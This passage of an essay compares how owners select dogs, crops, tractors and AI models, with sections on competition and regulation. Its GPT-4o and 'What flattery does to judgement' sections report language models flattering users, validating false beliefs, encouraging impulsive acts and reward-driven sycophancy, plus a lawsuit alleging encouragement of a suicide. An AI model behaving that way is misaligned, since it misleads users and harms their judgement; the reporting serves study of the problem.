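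Cannabis is a better candidate because growers bred it for more THC, which users consume directly and which makes them high. Mahmoud ElSohly and colleagues reported in *Changes in Cannabis Potency Over the Last 2 Decades* (2016) that samples seized in the United States contained about 4 per cent THC on average in 1995 and about 12 per cent in 2014. Breeding explains only part of the increase, since growers also turned to unfertilised flowers, which are stronger. Most users have no trouble stopping, but psychiatrists count repeated failed attempts to cut down among the signs of cannabis use disorder. Someone in that position keeps buying against his own considered wishes, and growers multiply the strains he buys. Boudry could fairly reply that the grower still decides what to plant and does it for money. The grower is indeed the breeder, but the purchase is explained by the drug's effect on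 the buyer rather than by the buyer's aims.

### The dog's face

People keep many dogs purely for company, so they are an obvious animal to test. In *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) argued that human preferences had changed the dog's face. They dissected the heads of four grey wolves and six dogs and found differences only around the eyes. The dogs had a distinct muscle that raises the inner eyebrow, while the wolves had only a few fibres or a tendon in its place. The paper is inconsistent about whether the one husky lacked this muscle or a neighbouring one. Raising the inner eyebrow makes a dog's eyes look bigger, like an infant's, and resembles an expression people make when they are sad. Strangers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves for about two minutes each. The median dog made the movement ten times and the median wolf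 twice, and only dogs made it at the highest intensities.

Later dissections make it unlikely that human taste produced the muscle. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do ‘puppy dog eyes’ too*, dissected ten coyotes and found the muscle well developed in the species. Sexton, Diogo and colleagues (2024), in *Raising an Eye at Facial Muscle Morphology in Canids*, also concluded that such muscles are not unique to dogs. de Souza‐Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found it in all 12 animals they examined from four South American species, whose ancestors separated from those of wolves and dogs 9 to 10 million years ago. The simplest explanation is that early members of the dog family had the muscle and grey wolves largely lost it.

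People may still have influenced how dogs use the muscle. De Souza-Junior's team cites evidence that dogs' facial muscles contain more fast-contracting fibres than wolves' do. But it also cites a 2021 experiment by Annika Bremhorst and colleagues that casts doubt on whether dogs raise their inner eyebrows as a signal to people. In the experiment, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, dogs received food either from an attentive person or from a machine with nobody present. The dogs raised their inner eyebrows more often when they were alone, and 94 per cent of these movements coincided with eye movements.

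Even a movement that is not a signal could help a dog if people respond to it. Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013), in *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage*, filmed shelter dogs for two minutes each and recorded how long they waited for a home. For the 27 dogs in the analysis, they fitted the curve

days in the shelter = 114.12 × (number of eyebrow raises)^−0.515

A dog that raised its eyebrows five times would wait 50 days on average to be adopted, and one that raised them 15 times would wait 28. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer. But the team compared 12 characteristics with waiting time, and none of the correlations remained significant after a standard correction for testing so many. Dogs that are adopted sooner also don't necessarily have more puppies. Kaminski and colleagues point out that this selection affects future dogs only if the adopted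 ones are not sterilised.

### Gaze and oxytocin

Miho Nagasawa and colleagues looked for a hormonal link between dogs and their owners in *Oxytocin-gaze positive loop and the coevolution of human-dog bonds* (2015). They measured oxytocin, a hormone that contributes to the attachment between mothers and infants, in the urine of 30 dogs and their owners before and after each pair spent half an hour together. In the eight pairs whose dogs gazed at their owners the longest, oxytocin rose in both dog and owner. Hand-raised wolves rarely looked their keepers in the eye and showed no such effect. In a second experiment, the researchers sprayed either oxytocin or salt water into dogs' noses. Female dogs given oxytocin gazed at their owners for longer, and the owners' own oxytocin then rose, although they had received none. The spray had no such effect with male dogs.

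Nagasawa's team inferred that dogs acquired a bonding loop during domestication, in which gazing raises oxytocin and oxytocin encourages more gazing. But the wolves in the comparison had not lived as ordinary pets, so upbringing could explain the difference. *Life experience rather than domestication accounts for dogs’ increased oxytocin release* (Wirobski, Range and colleagues, 2021) favours that explanation. *The Role of Oxytocin in the Dog–Owner Relationship* (Marshall-Pescini, Schaebs and colleagues, 2019) noted that it was also unclear whether oxytocin rose only with a dog's owner or with any person.

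In the other direction, Nagasawa, Ogawa and colleagues (2017), in *Intranasal Oxytocin Treatment Increases Eye-Gaze Behavior toward the Owner*, found that oxytocin spray also made dogs from Japanese breeds, which are genetically closer to wolves, gaze more at their owners. But the editorial *Oxytocin and Social Behaviour in Dogs and Other (Self-)Domesticated Species* warns that published studies seem biased towards positive results, and highlights an experiment by Thielke and colleagues in which the spray made dogs seek their owners less. Tancredi and Cardinali (2023), in *Being a Dog*, add that oxytocin can make dogs that feel threatened less friendly to people.

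Kaminski's team wrote that dogs "hijacked the human caregiving response". Hijacking implies that people lose something, and none of these experiments shows that they do. A person who enjoys a dog's gaze and becomes attached to the dog usually has what he wanted from a pet. The shelter study comes closer to showing a conflict of interest, because Waller's team thought it quite possible that the eyebrow movement does not predict whether a dog will make a good pet. If adopters often regretted choosing a dog by its expression and then did the same again, the case would pass the test. But the researchers recorded only how long each dog waited to be adopted, not whether its new owner was satisfied.

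### Popular breeds and sick breeds

Dog breed popularity provides a longer record of what people choose. In *Fashion vs. Function in Cultural Evolution* (2013), Stefano Ghirlanda and colleagues compared American Kennel Club registrations from 1926 to 2005 with each breed's health, lifespan and behaviour, including trainability and aggression. Popularity generally didn't correlate with these characteristics, except that more popular breeds tended to have more inherited disorders. Vets see more dogs of a popular breed, and researchers have more reason to study it, so they are likely to discover more of its disorders. The correlation therefore doesn't show that people prefer sick dogs or that popularity makes breeds sicker.

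Fashion can produce such a pattern even if no breed is especially attractive. Harold Herzog, Alexander Bentley and Matthew Hahn modelled this in *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (2004). In their model, most new owners copy the choice of a randomly chosen earlier owner, and a few introduce something new. If a breed has 5 per cent of registrations this year, its expected share of next year's copied choices is also 5 per cent, whatever the dogs are like. Chance moves the actual share up or down, and over many years a few breeds become very common. These breeds have not spread by pleasing people more than their rivals do. Neither the owners' interests nor the dogs' features explain their success, so taking the replicator's viewpoint does not help explain it either.

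Flat-faced dogs are a harder case, because people choose them partly for the shape that makes them ill. The French bulldog became the most registered breed in the United States in 2022. Its shortened skull can leave too little room for the soft tissue in the airway, so many of these dogs struggle to breathe or cool themselves. Rowena Packer and colleagues surveyed 2,168 owners of pugs, French bulldogs and bulldogs for *Great expectations, inconvenient truths, and the paradoxes of the dog-owner relationship* (2019). A fifth of the dogs had already had surgery for a problem related to their shape, and more than a third had trouble with heat. Yet about 71 per cent of owners rated their dog's health as very good or the best possible, and only 6.8 per cent thought their dog less healthy than average for its breed.

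In a follow-up paper published in 2020, *Come for the looks, stay for the personality?*, 93 per cent of the owners said they would choose the same breed again. But some owners don't recognise the illness, so this isn't clearly a case like the poodle's, where people know what they are getting and want more of it. In a 2012 study by Packer, 58 per cent of owners whose dogs showed clear signs of obstructed breathing said that their dog had no breathing problem. Many regarded the noise as normal for the breed. They had lived with their dogs and had time to reflect, but they didn't know that their dogs were ill, and knowing might have changed their minds. The harm also falls mostly on the dog, so an owner can be content with a choice that is bad for the animal.

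### The rise and retirement of GPT-4o

The best-documented case in AI is GPT-4o, a model that OpenAI released in May 2024 and used in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI completed an update that made the model strikingly sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or the users' own good. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

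OpenAI traced the problem to several changes in training, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. It believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the launch, a small group of users had tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers had reported that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and went ahead. Complaints and mocking screenshots spread over the weekend. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

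Users supplied the ratings, but OpenAI decided to count a thumbs-up as a reward, how much to weigh it against other signals, and whether to release the result. It reversed the release within days. Users had not agreed to this use of their ratings. Someone who presses thumbs-up after a kind answer is responding to that answer, and may not want every future answer to be like it.

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5. It reported that in its own tests GPT-5 had reduced sycophantic replies from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent. Many subscribers protested, and within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said paying users would get GPT-4o back. He wrote that people's attachment to particular models felt "different and stronger" than their attachment to earlier technologies, and that removing the old models so suddenly had been a mistake. OpenAI also made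 GPT-5 warmer, and said its internal tests showed no increase in sycophancy.

In a 2026 paper, Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 social media posts and found two main reasons for the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Some people had built the model into their work, while others had come to regard it as a companion. Many also objected to having no choice. People could therefore want GPT-4o back without wanting flattery. GPT-5 also had a fault on its first day that made it perform worse than OpenAI intended.

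OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. Two weeks earlier, it had said in *Retiring GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, and OpenAI o4-mini in ChatGPT* (2026) that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That figure understates the demand, because people with free accounts could not select the model. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. It did say that users' liking for GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style had influenced GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

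Boudry contrasts deployed language models with genes, whose future numbers depend on their effects. GPT-4o is a partial exception. OpenAI brought it back in August because of how it had affected people, although the model had done nothing to bring this about. OpenAI later switched it off, but the trait users liked outlasted the model because OpenAI tried to reproduce it in the successors, much as dog breeders cross a favourite coat into a new breed.

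OpenAI remained the breeder throughout, but it is harder to say whether users were choosing against their considered interests. The April ratings don't settle this, because users gave them on the spot. The August protesters' choice was closer to a considered judgement, since they had used GPT-4o for months and could explain why they wanted it. For some users the outcome may have been terrible. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. Most users' experience was nothing like this, and judging whether they chose against their interests requires evidence about what flattery does to people who enjoy it.

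### What flattery does to judgement

Researchers had warned of the problem well before the April update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues examined the data that developers use to teach models which answers people prefer. Agreement with the user's views was among the best predictors that people would prefer an answer. People also sometimes chose a well-written sycophantic answer over a correct one. Rewarding whatever users prefer is therefore likely to produce some sycophancy, even when nobody wants it.

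In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 11 leading models for advice and found that they endorsed what the user had done about 50 per cent more often than people did (49 per cent in the version *Science* published in March 2026). Some of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The team selected posts where the forum had judged the poster to be at fault, and the models still sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

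The 2025 version also reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read either a sycophantic or a more critical answer from an AI. In the other, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot set up to respond in one of these two ways. Sycophantic answers made people more convinced that they were in the right, by 62 per cent in the imagined disputes and 25 per cent in the real ones. Their willingness to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship fell by 28 and 10 per cent respectively. This may be because the sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person or consider that person's point of view.

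Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again. They also described both kinds of AI as objective about equally often, so they did not seem to notice the flattery. Cheng and colleagues found the effects across a broad population and concluded that anyone may be susceptible. But they measured intentions after a single conversation and did not follow up weeks later to ask who had apologised or whether participants were glad of the advice. Their results show that people prefer advice that makes them less willing to make peace, but not that people would still prefer it if they knew it had this effect.

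*Who's in Charge?* (2026), by Sharma, Miles McCain and two colleagues, comes closer to answering that question. They used an automated method to search 1.5 million real conversations with Anthropic's Claude for cases where the assistant might distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with its own or script the user's personal decisions. Serious cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but were more frequent when people talked about relationships. Users gave a thumbs-up to potentially harmful conversations more often than to ordinary ones.

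When there were signs that users had acted on value judgements or personal decisions the assistant had made for them, their approval fell below the normal level, and some said they should have trusted their own intuition. The test requires this gap between an immediate choice and a considered one. But users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated the conversations highly. Like the owners who think laboured breathing is normal in a pug, they could not regret a mistake they had not recognised. The pattern needs confirmation, because an automated classifier had to infer from the text what people later did, and few users rate their conversations.

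Developers may find it hard to give models the warmth that people like without also making them sycophantic. Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five models to sound warmer for *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025). The warmer models had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with false beliefs, especially when the user sounded sad. This resembles a correlated response in breeding, where selecting for one trait also changes another. If OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic, the two traits can be separated, but the evidence for that comes from the company's internal tests.

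An owner can make the same mistake with software that only its staff use. Suppose an insurer's claims handlers misjudge 20 cases in every 100. Configuration A corrects those 20 errors and agrees with the other 80 judgments, while configuration B always agrees. The handlers approve 90 per cent of the answers that agree with them and 50 per cent of those that contradict them. A gets 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.5 = 82 approvals and B gets 90, so an insurer that copies the configuration with more approvals will copy B, which leaves all 20 errors uncorrected.

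Suppose the handlers rate the same answers again after six months, when they know how each claim turned out. They approve 90 per cent of the correct answers and 10 per cent of the wrong ones. A gets 90 approvals, while B gets 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.1 = 74. An insurer that sees the second set of ratings and switches to A has corrected an ordinary selection error. If it instead keeps copying B because the handlers enjoy working with it, B's agreeableness explains its spread better than the insurer's aims do.

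## How competition between owners narrows their choices

Suppose the insurer switches to configuration A, which corrects its claims handlers' errors. It may still have to give A up if rivals run something cheaper and lower their premiums. American farmers faced this kind of pressure throughout the twentieth century.

### Cochrane's treadmill

In *Farm Prices: Myth and Reality* (1958), the agricultural economist Willard Cochrane asked why farmers who kept adopting better methods didn't become richer. He answered that they were on a treadmill, and had to keep adopting new methods just to avoid becoming poorer.

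Suppose many small firms each sell 100 units of the same product at a price of 10, and each unit costs 9 to make. Every firm earns 100 × (10 − 9) = 100. Then a new configuration cuts the unit cost to 7. The first firm to adopt it still sells at 10, because one small firm hardly affects the market, so it earns 100 × (10 − 7) = 300. Once most firms have adopted it, competition has pushed the price down to 8. The adopters now earn 100 × (8 − 7) = 100, the same as before, while a firm that kept the old configuration loses 100 × (9 − 8) = 100.

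Refusing the new configuration costs a firm 200 at both stages. Early on, the firm earns 100 instead of 300, and later it loses 100 instead of earning 100. It can survive indefinitely on the smaller profit, but the losses will eventually use up its savings. The firm therefore has less choice at the later stage, although the new configuration is no better than before and nobody has threatened the firm. Customers, meanwhile, pay a fifth less, so competition that hurts the firms may benefit everyone else.

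Farmers can't keep the gain because thousands of them sell the same product and none can control its price, according to Weltagrarbericht's *Historical Analysis of the Effectiveness of AKST Systems in Promoting Innovation*, part of an international assessment of agricultural research. Each therefore produces as much as possible at the going price. But people don't eat much more when food gets cheaper. If demand rises by only 0.2 per cent for each 1 per cent fall in price, 4 per cent more output lowers the price by about 20 per cent, as in the example. The Canadian Agri-Food Policy Institute's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) adds that supply has generally grown more than demand in the long run. Teigen's *Agricultural Policy, Technology Adoption, and Farm Structure* gives the same explanation for falling farm incomes in the United States.

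Weltagrarbericht also reports that the farmers slowest to change are often too poor, old or ill to adopt the new method. They eventually give up farming and sell their land, usually to the farmers who adopted early and made windfall profits.

The example assumes that the price falls by as much as the cost. A firm with loyal customers or few rivals can keep more of the saving. An insurer is also less exposed than a wheat farmer. If handling claims makes up a tenth of its costs, a configuration that does the job for 7 instead of 9 lowers its total costs by only about 2 per cent, and some customers would pay 2 per cent more for an insurer that gets their claim right. A transcription agency has much less room to refuse the cheaper configuration, because its customers can hardly tell one accurate transcript from another and the AI does most of the work.

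### Growth without a change of mind

Firms on the treadmill change their methods because refusing has become too expensive. One configuration can also replace another without any owner's preference changing.

Imagine 100 owners with one copy each. Ninety prefer a cautious configuration that returns 2 per cent a quarter, and ten prefer a faster one that returns 10 per cent. All of them spend their returns on more copies of the kind they like. After *n* quarters the cautious owners have 90 × 1.02ⁿ copies and the others have 10 × 1.10ⁿ. The two totals are equal when

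(1.10/1.02)ⁿ = 9

which gives *n* = ln 9 / ln(1.10/1.02), or about 29 quarters. So after a little over seven years, half of all copies are of the fast kind, and after another seven the fast kind has about 90 per cent. Ninety of the 100 owners still prefer the cautious one.

The cautious owners' 90 copies have grown to about 160 by the time the two kinds are level, so these owners have not become poorer. But a supplier that designs its next model for whoever buys the most copies will increasingly design it for the other ten owners.

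The Price equation, which also describes how training changes a model's answers, can separate this kind of growth from changes of mind. Let *z* be 1 for a copy of the fast kind and 0 for a cautious one, and let *w* be the number of copies that each copy becomes in a quarter. Then the share of the fast kind, *z̄*, changes by

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄* + E(*w*Δ*z*)/*w̄*

The first term measures how much faster the fast kind multiplies. The second measures switching, since Δ*z* is 1 when an owner converts a cautious copy to the fast kind and 0 when the owner leaves it alone. In the first quarter the average growth factor *w̄* is 0.9 × 1.02 + 0.1 × 1.10 = 1.028, and the covariance is 0.9 × 0.1 × (1.10 − 1.02) = 0.0072. The first term is therefore 0.0072/1.028, or 0.7 percentage points. No owner converts a copy, so the second term is zero and the share rises from 10 to 10.7 per cent.

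If three of the cautious owners switch at the end of that quarter, the second term becomes 0.03 × 1.02/1.028, or about 3 percentage points, and the share rises to 13.7 per cent. Most of that quarter's change comes from owners switching. The equation doesn't show why they switched, which may be because they found the fast configuration better, copied a neighbour or feared for their business. The treadmill can affect both terms, because some refusers switch while others go bankrupt and their copies disappear from the count.

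The figure of 29 quarters depends on strong assumptions: every owner reinvests everything, a copy always costs the same, nobody borrows, and no owner enters or leaves. If owners reinvested only half their returns, the fast kind would need about 57 quarters to reach half. The figure also assumes that returns stay constant however common each kind becomes, whereas on Cochrane's treadmill the early profits vanish. But how quickly the fast kind spreads depends on the gap between the two returns, which can persist while profits shrink. If competition took five percentage points off both returns, the fast kind would reach half after about 28 quarters. By then the cautious owners, with a return of −3 per cent, would be down to 38 copies.

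### How American farmers gave up the horse

American farms had more than 24 million horses and mules in 1910, or three or four for the average farm, according to White's *Economic History of Tractors in the United States*. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) reports that the number peaked at 26.7 million in 1918 and had fallen below 3 million by 1960. Between 1910 and 1960, tractors went from a rarity to more than 4.5 million. The 1954 agricultural census was the first to find more tractors than horses and mules, with about 4.69 million against 4.1 million (Southeast AgNet, 2026).

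Farmers replaced the horse one job at a time. Early tractors were good at ploughing, which took about 60 per cent of the power needed in a year to grow wheat, but they were too heavy and low to work among growing maize or cotton. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, finds that tractors spread quickly in the few jobs they suited, but no further until manufacturers made them more versatile. The Farmall of 1924 could cultivate between rows of growing crops, and rubber tyres, which arrived in 1932, made tractors better at hauling. In 1940 about four-fifths of farms with a tractor still kept horses or mules, but within a few years most farms no longer needed them.

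In 1920 only 1.5 per cent of farms had a stallion, so relatively few people controlled the supply of foals, but these breeders responded to prices. Olmstead and Rhode divide the price of a grown horse by the cost of rearing one. When the ratio is below 1, the breeder loses money. The ratio and the breeding rate fell sharply together in the early 1920s, recovered a little in the mid-1930s and then fell again. Breeders decided every mating, but those who wanted to stay in business had little say over how many horses to breed.

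For a while, the spread of tractors also made it cheaper to keep using horses. As farmers gave up horses, feed became cheaper and the price of a grown horse fell. By 1925 that price, adjusted for inflation, was less than half its 1915 level. Farmers on the Great Plains who bought tractors helped farmers in the South to go on using mules. Earlier studies had found little difference in cost between horses and tractors, but Olmstead and Rhode argue that this was temporary. Horses were competitive because they were selling for less than it cost to replace them, and at that price breeders had no reason to produce more.

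Meanwhile the tractor put pressure on all farmers through the price of food. Each year a working horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland. The area that fed horses and mules shrank from 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960, and farmers used the freed land to produce food for sale. Olmstead and Rhode think this almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices, which would have reduced farmers' income whether or not they still used horses.

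Tractor owners also expanded their farms. In a 1916 survey in Illinois, about a third of those who found their tractors profitable had taken on more land, 120 acres on average. In the Dakotas, 44 per cent of adopters had done so. Olmstead and Rhode estimate from figures for each state from 1920 to 1959 that larger farms led to more tractors and that tractors led to larger farms. They had no records of individual farmers' decisions, so the estimate can't show who bought out whom. They also calculate, more roughly, that the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960 without the tractor.

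Many farmers had good reasons of their own to replace their horses with tractors, so it would be wrong to conclude that competition forced most of them to switch. A tractor got the work done on time without hired help, and it didn't need feeding in winter. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba, 1959) cites a 1943 study in which replacing mules with a tractor cut the operating cost per acre of some jobs by up to half. The Horse Association of America blamed tractors for making farmers dependent on machine and oil companies. But in 1955 tractors, fuel and repairs made up only about 6 per cent of farmers' production and living expenses.

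Competition mattered most to farmers who would rather have kept their horses. Some were so attached to their horses that they kept the old ones after buying a tractor. In 1940 only 6 per cent of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms went to federally inspected slaughterhouses. By 1956 the share was nearly half, and most of the meat was fed to dogs and cats.

Some farmers held out, and in 1954, 17 per cent of farms still had horses or mules but no tractor. Many were small cotton and tobacco farms, where a tractor would have stood idle most of the time. Csorba notes that many of these farmers had full-time jobs elsewhere, so their wages could cover the cost of farming without one. By January 1999 the United States again had 5.3 million horses and other equines, almost all kept for recreation. Their owners don't have to sell anything at the market price, so they are under no pressure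 to replace their horses when a neighbour buys a tractor.

### Are firms on a treadmill with AI?

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, expect competition to push companies into automating work and handing over control to AI. Some managers already act as if refusing AI were impossible. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told his staff that he expected everyone to use AI and that their use of it would count in performance reviews. Teams that wanted to hire first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. That August Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had given his engineers a few days to start using AI coding tools and had dismissed some who had no good excuse for not doing so.

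These orders show what the two men believed about competition, but they are poor evidence that AI made either company more competitive. They also make usage figures harder to interpret, because an employee who can lose his job for ignoring a tool may use it even if it doesn't help him.

Fear of rivals can influence owners before any rival has gained an advantage. In IBM's 2025 survey of 2,000 chief executives, 64 per cent said the risk of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Respondents also reported that only a quarter of their AI projects had delivered the expected return. IBM sells AI, and the first question was about technology in general, but the answers suggest that owners may give up a choice to avoid a competitive loss they have not yet suffered.

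*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) reports that deep adoption of AI among these large American companies rose from 1 per cent in 2022 to 5.7 per cent in 2025, and that technology companies accounted for two-thirds of it. This suggests that companies did not yet need deep adoption to survive in 2025, since most of the largest were not in trouble without it. That may change, because AI has improved a great deal since then and large companies can survive a few bad years before falling behind puts them out of business.

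*From the firm- to the application-level* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on whether firms that adopt AI grow faster. Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson found that American firms that invested in AI between 2010 and 2018 grew faster, mainly because they developed new products. The growth was concentrated among larger firms. In France, Aghion and colleagues found higher sales and employment among firms that used AI between 2018 and 2020, but the effect varied by job, from positive for computer security to slightly negative for administrative work. Both studies mostly cover AI that predates current language models, and firms that were already growing may have had more money to spend on AI.

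Chen and Stratton's study of 200 million work events found moderate gains in programming output with the newer tools, and no loss of quality. But *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* found no significant association between adoption and revenue per employee. Adopters may still have grown faster, since a firm that doubles both its staff and its sales has the same revenue per employee.

Successful firms may adopt more AI, so comparing firms can overstate how much AI raises sales. Experiments avoid this problem. In *Generative AI and Sales Productivity*, Fang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran randomised trials with millions of users and products on an international shopping platform. The effect on sales ranged from nothing detectable to 16.3 per cent, depending on how much the AI improved on what the platform already did. The four successful uses together were worth about $5 a year per consumer. A retailer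 would lose substantial sales by refusing some of these uses and no detectable sales by refusing others. The trials measured only short-term effects on one platform, and competitors could erase its gains by adopting the same tools.

*How Organizations Use AI* (2026) uses OpenAI's internal data to divide the growth of ChatGPT Enterprise, its workplace product, into changes within firms and differences between them, a split somewhat like the Price equation's. It describes adoption as broad but uneven. To estimate the equation's first term, however, researchers would also need to know whether the firms that use the product most outgrow their competitors as businesses.

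Even clear evidence that adopters do better would not show how much choice other firms have. In the treadmill example, adopters earn 200 more than refusers both when refusers are still profitable and when they are heading for bankruptcy, so researchers could not tell these stages apart by measuring only that difference. They would have to follow firms that refuse a particular use of AI and see whether those firms make a smaller profit or lose money. So far the evidence shows that some uses of AI give firms an advantage and that many managers feel pressure to adopt it, but not that refusing generally puts firms out of business.

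### Aircraft and reactors

Boudry and Friederich use aviation and nuclear power to argue that competition need not favour dangerous technology. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer. They credit better engineering, regulation, and passengers who avoid airlines with a poor record. Their example is Pan Am, which went bankrupt partly because of legal settlements after the 1988 bombing of one of its aircraft over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures.

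Nuclear energy now causes very few deaths for the amount of energy it produces, even counting accidents and waste, although early critics feared that operators rushing to build cheap reactors would neglect safety. Boudry and Friederich conclude that competition can be compatible with safety if customers want it, regulators insist on it and courts make companies pay for harm.

These conditions work by changing what each configuration costs its owners. Suppose the configuration that costs 7 a unit also injures customers, and courts make its owners pay an average of 3 a unit in damages. Its real cost is then 10, so a firm that keeps the old configuration at 9 has the advantage. If the damages average only 1, the real cost is 8 and firms will still adopt it. A liability law can therefore be too weak to protect a careful owner from careless rivals.

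Many nuclear reactors belonged to state monopolies or to utilities whose regulated prices covered their costs, so nuclear power is a weaker example of competition than it looks. A better test came when American states opened their electricity markets around the turn of the century and utilities sold many reactors to companies that had to compete on price. Catherine Hausman found in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) that safety at these reactors did not get worse and by some measures improved. The federal safety regulator remained in charge, and the new owners had a strong reason to avoid faults, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

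The record in aviation is also good on the whole. The United States stopped controlling air fares after 1978 but kept its safety rules, and accident rates went on falling. Yet Nancy Rose found in 1990 that less profitable airlines, especially smaller ones, tended to have more accidents, as one would expect if price competition leaves less money for safety. Aircraft makers face competitive pressure too. When Airbus offered airlines a more efficient A320, Boeing put new engines on its old 737 instead of designing a new aircraft, and tried to spare airlines the cost of retraining pilots in simulators. Two of the resulting 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

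Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI may be harder to regulate than nuclear reactors. Engineers know the main ways a reactor can fail, such as losing its coolant, and can write rules for each. General-purpose AI can cause harm in many ways that nobody has listed. Boudry and Friederich reply that AI's many uses will also lead to many tests and rules. But those don't help an owner who wants to refuse a cheap, obedient configuration with a fault that no rule covers.

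Customers are also less likely to notice AI failures than air crashes, which make the news within the hour. If claims software wrongly rejects one claim in fifty, each rejected customer sees only their own letter, and the insurer's record may look no worse than its rivals'. Most people may want an insurer that judges claims carefully, but they can't reward one with their business unless they can tell which insurers do.

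### What makes refusal affordable

Organic farmers have refused synthetic fertiliser and most modern pesticides for decades, and many make a good living. In the treadmill example, a refuser whose costs are 9 when the market price is 8 could earn its original 100 if customers paid 10, which is 25 per cent above the market price. David Crowder and John Reganold compared organic with conventional farming for 55 crops in *Financial Competitiveness of Organic Agriculture on a Global Scale* (2015). Organic produce sold for about 30 per cent more, which made organic farming 22 to 35 per cent more profitable than conventional farming. At conventional prices, organic farming would have been less profitable.

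The extra that shoppers pay for organic food depends on a legal definition of "organic" and on inspectors, because shoppers can't tell by looking how a farmer grew a carrot. An insurer could similarly charge more for a policy that promises a person will read every large claim, but it would need an independent auditor to check that this happens.

Heritage breeds, the traditional varieties that modern strains have displaced, also survive because they sell at higher prices and their owners are enthusiastic about them. In the 2000s, American farmers raised about 25,000 heritage turkeys a year for sale, compared with more than 200 million industrial ones. Breeders can still choose heritage turkeys and find buyers, but they have almost no effect on what most turkeys are like. Similarly, the ninety cautious owners could keep their favourite configuration without stopping the other from becoming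 the most common.

Governments have also tried to protect farmers from falling prices. According to IATP, an American farm policy institute, older farm programmes limited supply to keep prices above the cost of production. Later ones let prices fall and paid farmers part of the difference. Farmers spent most of that money on seed, fertiliser and machinery to produce still more. In the example, a government that guaranteed a price of 10 would save the refuser from losses, but the adopters would earn 300 and could use it to buy the refuser's land. Limiting how much each farm may sell would slow that expansion too.

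A ban can let producers give up a practice without losing sales to competitors who keep it, provided it covers everyone who sells in the same market. In 2008 Californians voted to ban cramped cages for laying hens from 2015. The ban applied only to farms in California, so producers elsewhere could have kept using the cages and undercut Californian farms. In 2010 the state extended the rule to all fresh eggs sold there, wherever the hens lived. Farmers who wanted to give hens more room no longer had to compete in Californian shops with eggs from cramped cages. However, farmers who preferred the cages could no longer use them for eggs sold in the state, and shoppers there could no longer buy the cheaper eggs.

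Owners who would all rather refuse may want to agree to do so when no law requires it, but competition law can block the agreement. Dutch supermarkets, processors and poultry farmers planned together to stop selling the fastest-growing chickens by 2020. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority objected, having found that shoppers valued the plan's improvements at 82 cents a kilogram, while the plan would cost them €1.46. The supermarkets then switched to slower-growing chickens separately, partly under pressure from animal welfare campaigners. In 2020 the authority reported that the chickens on sale were living better than the plan would have required.

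Here competition helped to spread the more expensive bird, because a few large chains wanted to match one another on welfare as well as price. If insurers all preferred to have a person read large claims, an agreement among them to do so might raise the same legal objection. They could then ask for a law that binds them all, or one insurer could go first and hope that enough customers care.

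## How farmers came to depend on what they farmed

California could ban cramped cages because farmers had other ways to produce eggs. A country that lives on grain could not ban grain farming, even if the ban applied equally to everyone, because most of its people would starve. Yet people lived without farming for most of their history, so at some point they must have come to depend on it. The popular explanation is that wheat domesticated people.

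### From Rindos to Harari

David Rindos argued in 1984 that farming could begin without anyone inventing it, and wrote that one could say plants chose people. In his account, foragers protected and spread the plants they ate without meaning to. Plants that grew well near people became more common, people who ate them had more children, and each change encouraged the other.

Many archaeologists of the time saw domestication as one of humanity's great inventions, and Spengler and colleagues write that Rindos "was essentially run out of academia". His ideas later came back into favour. In 2010 Dorian Fuller, who studies ancient plant remains, declared that the field had undergone a paradigm shift, from seeing domestication as quick and deliberate to seeing it as slow and unplanned.

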